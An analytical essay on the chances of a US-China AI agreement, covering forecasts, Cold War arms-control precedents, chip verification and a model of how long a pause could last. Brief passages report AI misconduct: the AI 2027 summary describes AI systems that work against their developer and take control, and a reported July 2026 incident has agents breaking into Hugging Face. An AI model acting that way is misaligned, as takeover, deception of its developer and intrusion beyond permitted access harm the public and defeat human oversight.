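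The clearest sign of a breakthrough would be a commitment that restricted an American or Chinese company, such as a promise to test certain models before release and share the results. Shared testing methods alone would be a smaller step. Either government could also show that it wanted the talks by sending technical experts to a scheduled session and publishing an agenda.

The AI dialogue has so far taken place inside the trade talks, so it is unclear whether both governments want it for its own sake. The trade truce expires in January 2027, so the best test may come soon. If the truce lapses or Washington issues another round of chip rules, and officials still meet to discuss AI, both governments probably do value the dialogue itself. If the AI talks end with the truce, they were probably a concession made to secure it.

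## Estimating the chance of a US-China agreement on AI

It should become clear within months whether the AI talks outlast the trade truce, but it is harder to judge whether Washington and Beijing will agree on anything firmer in the next five years. Some people have estimated the chance, but nearly all of them have asked about a treaty, the most ambitious kind of agreement.

### Published forecasts

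The oldest such question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, opened in March 2024. The table compares it with three other Metaculus questions, the nearly identical *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* and two shorter ones, and with *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* on Manifold, where people bet with play money. "Frontier" AI means the most advanced models. AGI (artificial general intelligence) would do most mental work at least as well as people.

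| Question | Platform | Date | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | Metaculus | October 2024 | 1% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 | No by 2025 |
| The same question a year later | Metaculus | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Open |
| Such a treaty is "signed by the US and China" | Metaculus | Before 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 | Open |
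| The two agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% | Open |
| They reach an AI treaty, if Washington bans TikTok or forces its sale | Metaculus | Undated | 1% | No |
| An enforced international halt to frontier AGI development before 2034 | Manifold | Undated | 23% | Open |

Changing "party to" to "signed by" in the question raised the 2030 figure from about 20 per cent to 35. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, as with SALT II, which Carter signed but the Senate never approved. That hardly explains a 15-point rise, though, and the more likely reason is that only about twenty people answered each question. Manifold traders gave an enforced halt about the same chance as Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty that merely monitors AI, although a halt is much harder to agree on. Unless the traders had in mind a halt without China, one of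 the two groups is badly wrong.

The forecasts with deadlines agree more closely when converted to yearly rates. A 20 per cent chance in October 2024 of a treaty by the start of 2030 works out at about 4 per cent a year, and so does 16 per cent in October 2025. The forecast fell because there was one year less to reach a treaty, not because forecasters had become more pessimistic. The 9 per cent forecast from June 2026, made by 144 forecasters on a different question, comes to slightly under 4 per cent a year.

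None of these questions covers a joint statement or a working incident channel, so the channel announced in September 2026 doesn't count toward any of them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* separates a dialogue about risks from a negotiation over limits. It places the former Biden official Chris McGuire, who wants constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's, among those who favor negotiation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) has a better design for forecasters, in which Metaculus's professional forecasters estimate the odds of individual confidence-building measures between the two countries.

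A carefully worded forecasting question can still exclude the kind of event it was meant to capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. On 12 June the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

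Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about international rules in general. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. On a scale from 0 (fragmented governance) to 100 (coherent governance), the average expectation for 2035 was 32. More respondents named a US-China agreement than any other route to binding multilateral rules, though the Council's summary calls it a "dim prospect". The survey did not ask for a probability. About 84 per cent of respondents were based in North America and 3 per cent in East Asia, so the results are a poor guide to thinking in Beijing.

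*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes AI systems that begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off a race between the United States and China. In one ending the race continues, and AI systems with their own goals take control. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company finds evidence that its best system is working against it, withdraws the system and builds a safer one, and a deal with China follows later. The slowdown ending describes a possible route to a deal without saying how likely it is, but it matters that alarm in the United States comes before the agreement with China. Metaculus has turned the scenario's milestones into questions that it can score (ChristianWilliams 2025, *Forecast AI 2027*).

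### What carries over from the earlier cases

Trump and Xi can still settle a lot between themselves. They planned four meetings in 2026, and the June directive shows how far a president can restrict an AI company without a new law. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators were divided in May. Semafor quoted the Republican James Lankford supporting talks that lead to "some kind of international agreement", while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal was more cautious.

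Some agreements would be easier to keep secret than others. A few officials could draft a statement or set up an alert line as quietly as Kissinger arranged his trip, so outsiders should expect little notice. A limit on training large models would involve chip makers, data-centre operators and engineers on both sides, and some of them would talk. Attentive observers should therefore get more warning of firmer agreements.

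Distrust of gestures has already led analysts to miss one positive development in US-China relations on AI. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* reports that analysts expected rivals to put AI on or near the nuclear button, although everyone knew that the systems of the time were unreliable. A few years later, Biden and Xi pledged to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries also distrust each other. Fudan University scholars describe both Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors in American chips and a White House memorandum that accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

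The two governments keep their limits private, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, but their public statements suggest where those limits might already overlap. According to aisafetychina, Bessent said in May that the talks aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have such models. A deal on that alone would resemble the partial test ban, which left out the question the parties could not settle.

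### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with earlier targets of arms control on eight dimensions. Dasdan acknowledges that the ratings are one author's judgements.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Motives for building it | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic together |
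| Separating civilian from military use | Difficult | Difficult, though enrichment is partly visible | Not feasible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Materials can be observed | Software is hard to observe, large computing sites less so |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Mixed | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copies |
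| Time available for a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

On most rows, the prospects for agreement look worse for AI. But the biological weapons ban also scored badly on verification, and governments still signed it. Difficult verification seems to reduce the chance that governments will keep a treaty more than the chance that they will sign it.

AI's civilian uses may be the greater obstacle to signing. The test ban cost almost nothing outside the armed forces, whereas a cap on training AI models would reduce companies' sales and both countries' economic growth. The companies are also political actors in a way that bomb factories never were. Nearly 70 per cent of the experts surveyed by Brandt and Segal expect the leading AI laboratories to gain more political leverage than any other non-state actor, and several laboratory heads joined the G7 leaders at their summit in June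 2026.

The speed of AI development makes an agreement harder to draft. Negotiators spent five years on the test ban, but what counted as a nuclear explosion did not change in that time. AI models change within months, so a clause about a particular ability may be out of date before anyone signs it.

Verifying an agreement may be possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Because the largest runs need many specialised chips, inspectors could track the chips instead of reading the software. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so the limits would have to tighten over time, which restricts how long they could hold.

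The difficulty of checking matters less if a government has little to gain by cheating. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and restraining alone is worth 0. How sure each must be that the other will hold back then depends on what racing is worth:

| Value of racing alone | Value if both race | Restraint pays if the chance that the other restrains is above |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | No chance is high enough |
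| 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The other two are trust dilemmas, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. Dasdan thinks AI plausibly fits the first row, but acknowledges formal models in which it does so only for some parameter values. Dasdan also acknowledges Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A frightening accident could move both governments down the table by lowering the value of winning. Inspections instead raise each side's confidence that the other is holding back.

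### Is the race real?

How much each government values winning is also central to a dispute about whether the two countries are racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if officials fear China. Participants at a conference described in Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) complained that nobody had properly defined the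 "AGI race".

Others reply that there is still a race even if only one country is committed to it. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in 2024, arguing that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the systems safe and then let Washington negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a war to prevent such a lead, and that Washington would use the lead to work on safety. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* adds that China has enough skilled engineers to build very powerful systems and lacks only scale, so controls can delay but not stop it.

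Events since then have weakened part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. In June 2026 the American government cut off foreigners from two models, and in November it tightened the chip rules again. Judged by secrecy and controls, the rivalry looked more like an arms race at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues had feared this, since talk of a race can push China into one.

The dispute over whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first mainly matters for estimating the chance of an agreement to limit AI. If it is not, it would give up little by accepting a limit, and American officials who assume otherwise will underestimate the odds of one. If it is, the two countries could still agree to open a communication channel or restrict criminals' access to AI, because rivals in an arms race have often made narrower agreements.

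### A conditional forecast

One way to build an estimate is to separate years with a shock, such as a serious AI accident, from quiet years. Let "deal" mean a published agreement that commits both governments to something specific about AI. Suppose a shock has a 20 per cent chance each year, a deal follows a shock 25 per cent of the time, and a deal arrives in 3 per cent of the other years. The chance in any one year is then

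(0.20 × 0.25) + (0.80 × 0.03) = 0.05 + 0.024 = 7.4 per cent.

Over five years it is 1 − 0.926^5, or about 32 per cent. Halving or doubling one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Number changed | Five-year chance if halved | Five-year chance if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a shock (20%) | 23% | 47% |
| Chance that a deal follows a shock (25%) | 22% | 48% |
| Chance of a deal in a quiet year (3%) | 27% | 40% |

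The estimate depends slightly more on the chance that a deal follows a shock than on any other factor, and that chance has the least evidence behind it. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but Moscow denied the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for thirteen years. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 70 per cent consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results show only that more than 70 per cent think an accident would make governance more coherent if it happened.

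The 20 per cent yearly chance of a shock is too high if only disasters count. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. These answers imply a chance of roughly 3 to 4 per cent a year. Using 4 per cent instead of 20 lowers the yearly chance of a deal to 3.9 per cent and the five-year chance to 18 per cent, which is close to the rate the Metaculus treaty forecasts imply.

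But smaller incidents may be enough to make governments act. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in fell far short of the survey's threshold. The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that recent incidents of this kind made them urgent, but warned against expecting a treaty. Washington and Beijing announced the incident channel two months after the break-in. They had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the break-in cannot explain the dialogue and may not explain the channel.

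A shock can also make a deal less likely. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought that a US-China conflict would fragment AI governance. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a rupture that rules out a deal for the rest of the period, the five-year chance of a deal drops from 32 to about 28 per cent.

The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a deal. If only one deal in four included limits that each side could check, the five-year chance of such a deal would be about 9 per cent. The chance of another joint statement in that period must be well above 90 per cent.

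### Signs that should move the estimate

The table applies Bayes' rule to some possible signs, starting from 7.4 per cent for the coming year. The ratios are rough judgements.

| Sign | How many times as likely if a deal is coming | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Another friendly summit statement about AI | 1.1 | 8% |
| Officials hold AI talks after the trade truce has lapsed | 2 | 14% |
| A government drops a condition, such as easier access to chips | 3 | 19% |
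| The two sides jointly test a way of checking data centres | 5 | 29% |
| New chip controls, or new accusations of copying | 0.8 | 6% |
| A government takes over a leading AI laboratory or makes its work secret | 0.5 | 4% |
| Shots exchanged near Taiwan | 0.2 | 2% |

Chip controls should lower the estimate only slightly, because Washington has imposed them in good and bad periods alike. A forecaster should not multiply the likelihood ratios of signs that have the same cause. For example, a summit, a warm communiqué and a cheerful interview with Bessent should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

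### Avoiding wishful forecasts

Someone who has read about Sadat and Gorbachev may start to mistake routine diplomatic meetings for breakthroughs. Traders betting on a ceasefire in Ukraine in early 2025 made a similar error.

One safeguard is to lower an estimate with a fixed deadline as time passes. If the chance of a deal within five years is 32 per cent and nothing relevant happens, the estimate should fall to about 27 per cent after one year, 21 after two, 14 after three and 7 after four. A forecaster who still says 32 per cent after two such years has become more optimistic and should be able to explain why.

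The Brier score gives a rough guide to how much correction is safe. If the true yearly chance is 7.4 per cent, always forecasting zero and always forecasting 15 per cent add almost the same expected penalty compared with forecasting 7.4 per cent. Forecasting 50 per cent adds more than 30 times as much. Someone who suspects that analysts have been too gloomy can therefore double a small estimate at little risk, but should not raise it to 50 per cent without evidence as strong as the joint test in the table.

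Analysts also benefit from forecasting a rupture alongside a deal. An analyst who raises the estimated chance of a deal after a summit should say whether the chance of a rupture has fallen. If the estimate for a deal changes after every meeting and the estimate for a rupture never does, the analyst is probably responding to the mood of the meetings.

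## Preparing for a short opening

A government that gives an AI agreement a one-in-three chance over five years has to decide how much to prepare for something that will probably not happen. An opening is a limited period in which an agreement that was out of reach becomes possible. Several came between early 1989 and the end of 1991, and the people who had to use them had prepared to very different degrees.

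### Bush's slow start in 1989

George H. W. Bush became president six weeks after Gorbachev announced his troop cuts at the United Nations. On 15 February 1989 Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. According to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*, after the State Department produced a draft, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had Robert Blackwill and Condoleezza Rice of his staff begin a new study. He ruled out a summit until they finished, because he thought an early one would only give Gorbachev a propaganda victory.

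Bush presented the result in a speech in Texas on 12 May. He offered to "move beyond containment", the policy of hemming in Soviet power that Washington had followed since the 1940s, but said Moscow would have to earn a new relationship. He did not meet Gorbachev as president until December.

The new administration had plans and contacts available throughout the delay. The Reagan administration had left a working agenda and a half-finished treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and Jack Matlock, the ambassador in Moscow, urged Washington to carry on with both. Henry Kissinger had met Gorbachev three days before the inauguration. The new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, guessed on television that Gorbachev would ultimately fail, and the White House quickly distanced itself from the remark. The National Interest reports that people still suspected the administration of wanting to let Gorbachev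 struggle.

Historians disagree about how much harm the pause did. In a book summarised in the National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017), Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton argue that Cold War preconceptions led to missed opportunities for arms reductions. The essay *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* defends the slow pace, arguing that both sides needed years to learn new ways of dealing with each other, whereas in 1953 Stalin's successors had only a few months before the uprising in East Germany. It also says that policymakers deserve credit for doing nothing when the alternative is something foolish.

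The defence is stronger for Eastern Europe than for arms control. Poles and Hungarians were already negotiating their way out of Communist rule in the spring of 1989, so an early summit might have added little. But an arms treaty depended on Gorbachev's signature and his generals' obedience, and his hold over them weakened from the middle of 1990.

### German unity

By the end of 1989, Bush's advisers had decided to hurry because they were unsure that Gorbachev would stay in power. According to the CIA collection, they wanted to lock in as many agreements as possible that would survive a change of Soviet leader. They also wanted a united Germany inside NATO. Bush was the first Western leader to support unification without reservation, and he pressed Gorbachev on it for months before Gorbachev gave way on 31 May 1990.

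West Germany already had a legal route to unity. Article 23 of its 1949 constitution allowed other parts of Germany to join by declaration, and the Saarland had used it in 1957. The East German parliament voted on 23 August 1990 to do the same, and Germany was unified six weeks later. Without the article, the two states would probably have had to write a new constitution while the Soviet Union might still have withdrawn its recent consent.

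In 1952 West Germany set up a research council to work out how the two German economies might merge, but it closed the council in 1975, when détente made unity look remote. Officials then had to design a currency union in a few months in 1990. By the end of that year, East German industry was producing less than half as much as in 1989. Better plans might not have prevented this, since much of the industry could not compete at any realistic wage, but keeping the council open would have cost very little.

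### A treaty signed nineteen days before a coup

In March 1991 Scowcroft thought that "the window of opportunity appeared to be closing". James Baker, the secretary of state, compared the situation to a falling stock market and said "it was time to sell". Some reformers in Moscow agreed. Aleksandr Bovin, a commentator for *Izvestiya*, wrote that the two countries could at best hope to keep what they had already agreed.

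START, the treaty on long-range weapons, was the largest item left. Reagan opened the talks in 1982. By 1990, officers and arms manufacturers sat on all the Soviet negotiating teams and were demanding changes to the draft. The Gulf War also delayed the talks by months. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, the memoir of a retired general who had advised the White House on arms control, reports that about 100 issues were still open in mid-June 1991. Four of them were major, including the fate of the heaviest Soviet missiles.

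Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July. On 19 August hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. One of them was Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister whom Gorbachev had promoted in 1987 for his loyalty. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union broke up four months later. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations under START in May 1992.

The negotiators could settle 100 issues in six weeks only because they had spent nine years on the rest. They could also borrow inspection rules from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Rowny says in the *Engineer Memoirs* that Baker had carefully cultivated the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and lost the benefit when Shevardnadze resigned in December 1990. He is right that personal ties are a fragile form of preparation. The draft treaty was more durable, surviving both Shevardnadze's resignation and the collapse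 of the Soviet Union.

### Cuts without a treaty

The failed coup raised a new fear that thousands of small nuclear weapons could end up with whoever controlled the territory they were stored on. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to respond in kind. Gorbachev did so on 5 October, and by the following May all the Soviet short-range weapons were in Russia.

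The National Security Archive (2016) calls this "real disarmament at lightning speed" and points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Both governments had therefore already thought about what such cuts would involve. They saved time by leaving out verification, but when American officials complained in the 2000s that Russia had not carried out all its pledges, the two countries had no agreed inspections that could have settled the matter.

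### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Long-range weapons remained in four republics, and there were doubts about who controlled them. Bush's advisers disagreed about whether this was bad. The National Security Archive (2021) reports that Cheney wanted the Soviet Union to break up quickly, and that Baker reminded him of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. Scowcroft saw some benefit in dividing command of the missiles among several republics, since that might reduce the size of any attack. The White House did little to support a programme to secure the weapons, so senators and private foundations took the lead.

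*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects participants' accounts of what philanthropy contributed. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth 5 million dollars over five years. The money paid for research and for regular meetings among American and Soviet experts and members of Congress. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attended some of the meetings, as did the academics Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford.

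| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August | Nunn meets Gorbachev in Moscow after the coup and worries about control of the weapons |
| 13 November | Nunn and Congressman Les Aspin withdraw a Soviet aid plan for lack of support |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar on his new study of the Soviet arsenal, and he and their aides begin drafting a bill the same day |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast |
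| 25 November | The Senate approves the new plan by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | Bush signs it into law |

The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991 let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars on moving, storing and destroying Soviet weapons. By 2009 the programme it created had helped deactivate 7,514 warheads and destroy 768 intercontinental missiles.

The two attempts in November come close to an experiment on the effect of Carter's study, since the first plan failed and the second passed twelve days later in the same Congress, but other factors also helped the second bill. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat, and the new bill looked less like charity. Visitors from Moscow, among them a deputy minister of atomic energy, had told senators how bad things were. Nunn's staff were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis seems right to conclude that a bill might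 have passed without the foundations, though almost certainly not as fast.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington, complained a few years later that the programme had grown into a Pentagon bureaucracy without fulfilling its main purpose. The National Security Archive credits the programme with a central part in "proliferation in reverse", the removal of nuclear weapons from every former republic except Russia. But the programme was only partly responsible, because the short-range weapons had left Ukraine before much of the money was spent.

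### Scientists who worked on a test ban

Scientists had prepared even longer for a complete ban on nuclear tests, but achieved less. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, and at one in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the stations were not needed.

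In the summer of 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Under it, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which no American government had managed to do. According to Soskis, the Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations supported the group's experiments. Eight months later Gorbachev's negotiators offered inspections at any time and place for the missile treaty. The seismologists had helped to show that foreigners with instruments were tolerable, but Gorbachev had several other reasons for the offer.

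Governments signed a complete nuclear test ban in 1996, and the United States has still not ratified it. The expert group's work helped show what instruments could detect, but it took 34 years to reach a treaty, a long time to keep such a group together.

### What is ready for AI

Like the study Carter had ready in November 1991, the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 exist before any government has asked for them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs and track chips. In Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited ones.

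Part of the checking can be done by timing a chip's replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner cannot speed up the reply, and delaying it only makes the chip look further away. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it does not reveal what the chip is computing, so the proposals also need auditors.

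In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported American chips to stop smuggling. An agreement could use the same technology. But Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing backdoors, so they would want to examine the method or help design it. That takes time, and the two sides could start before they agree on anything else.

Contacts between experts are further along. Besides the Brookings dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent scientists from both countries. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Carnegie's meetings proved useful in 1991 because two senators who could write a law, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, already knew the experts. Scientists who meet only with each other would have to find such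 lawmakers after the opening had begun.

Judging by the public record, the incident channel announced in September 2026 has had the least preparation. The United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 1988, with permanent staff and standard message formats, after Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea for years. The centres soon carried the routine notices that the missile treaty required. Either government involved in the new channel could draft message formats for AI incidents now, without waiting for the other.

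### A model of how long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could maintain a pause in AI development if each feared that the other was secretly continuing. The leading country starts six months ahead. If only the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

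During a pause, both sides stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has four times its initial research capacity and needs 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

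Each country weighs four outcomes, which Gan values as follows:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other races

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and the cheat ends up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance *q* of being caught in time satisfies *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 = 2.5, which gives *q* = 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent. Inspectors need that chance within the time a breakout takes, so a faster breakout requires more intensive and more expensive monitoring. An agreement is worth 1.5 to each country (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

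| Months into the pause | Months a secret breakout needs | Detection rate needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when a breakout takes 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

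| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The other side needs one month to restart after an alarm | 14.8 |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

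On these numbers, Plan A's 60-month pause would need far cheaper monitoring or limits on the number of chips, since breakout time shrinks only because chips accumulate.

Rivals who are closer together have less time to begin an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement could begin at half the basic monitoring cost, but never at the full cost.

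The dates should not be taken as forecasts. Gan says the values of survival and control behind the four outcomes are not based on evidence, and the model leaves out what a country gives away by letting inspectors in, which was Khrushchev's main objection. When Gan uses the scenario's own, much higher risk of catastrophe in the game, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so countries may not reach an agreement even when one would work. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, and it is a reason to work on monitoring and restart plans early. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

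### What readiness is worth

Suppose an opening has a 10 per cent chance of coming in any year, and preparation raises the chance of using it from 30 to 60 per cent. Preparation then raises the yearly chance of an agreement from 3 to 6 per cent, so it is worth up to 3 per cent of the agreement's value each year. The net value is lower because preparation has a cost and because a missed opening sometimes comes back, as Austria's did.

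| Yearly chance of an opening | Odds of using it unprepared | Odds of using it prepared | Yearly worth of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 3% of the agreement's value |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 1% |
| 2% | 30% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10%, falling to 5% if a side prepares | 30% | 60% | Nothing |

MacArthur's last grant to Brookings was worth a million dollars a year. At a yearly probability of 3 per cent, spending that much pays for itself if the agreement is worth more than about 33 million dollars, which is far less than the value of preventing one serious accident. Technology for checking data centres would cost much more, but the same calculation applies.

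Nobody knows how often preparing for a short opening helps. One plan to aid the Soviet Union failed in November 1991 and the next succeeded, which suggests that a ready study and a trusted group can make a large difference within days. But this is one case, and people remember it because it worked. The work on sealed seismic stations in 1962 went unused.

### The case against preparing

A rival may read preparation as fear, as Chinese commentators did when they read the news of planned AI talks in July 2026. In the last row of the table, preparing halves the chance of an opening, which cancels the whole benefit. A government can avoid much of this risk by drafting in private, but it cannot test inspection methods with a rival without revealing its preparations to that rival. Bush's cuts of September 1991 are mildly reassuring, because Moscow answered a one-sided concession with its own instead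 of waiting for more.

An agreement can also constrain one side while the other cheats. Moscow signed the ban on biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme. Suppose the other side cheats with probability *c*, and the loss from being cheated is twice the gain from an honest agreement. The agreement is then worth (1 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 1 − 3*c*, of its full value. With a 20 per cent chance of cheating, readiness is worth 1.2 per cent a year instead of 3, and at one in three it is worth nothing. This is a strong argument against preparing to sign quickly, and a good reason to prepare to verify compliance.

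The most serious objection is that a country that slows down alone may gain nothing by it. Gan's model partly supports this. In the model, if the leader halts alone, the follower overtakes it after twelve months. A monthly ceiling on risk that applies only to the leader's companies raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up just when the models are most dangerous. A twelve-month halt spent on safety research cuts the chance to 29 per cent, but only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's programme stays dangerous, the chance is 94 per cent even with the halt.

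These results are evidence against slowing down unilaterally, but not against drafting an agreement, training inspectors or agreeing on message formats, none of which slows anyone's research. In practice, though, preparation can lead to slowing down, because a government that expects an agreement may put off building something it would need if the talks fail. Scowcroft feared this in 1989.

### Measures useful in both cases

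Some kinds of preparation are worth paying for even if no agreement ever comes.

| Measure | If an agreement becomes possible | If none does |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and research from theft | A secret breakout takes longer | Rivals and criminals gain less by copying |
| Keeping a register of advanced chips and where they are | Inspectors start from a known total | Customs officers can find smuggled chips |
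| Safety research | Both sides have more to offer each other | Accidents at home become less likely |
| Named staff and a standard form for reporting AI incidents | The channel works from its first day | The government can handle its own companies' incidents |
| A rehearsed plan for stopping and restarting large training runs | The threat to restart is believable | Officials can use it in a domestic emergency |

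Protection against theft may be the most worthwhile measure. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas leak to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, roughly the aim of chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5. Better security also gives a rival less to complain about than export controls do. But it would also slow the spread of safety methods unless companies deliberately published them.

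Expert meetings also help with preparation, though their value depends on who attends. They cost little, and even failed talks leave each side with people who know how the other defines its terms.

Drafters should also allow for the shrinking time by shortening the detection limit every six months and setting a date on which the pause ends unless both governments renew it. A one-year limit for detecting cheating would be adequate on the first day of Gan's pause. But if a country cheated in the twelfth month and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the limit, and the country would already have been ahead for more than a month.
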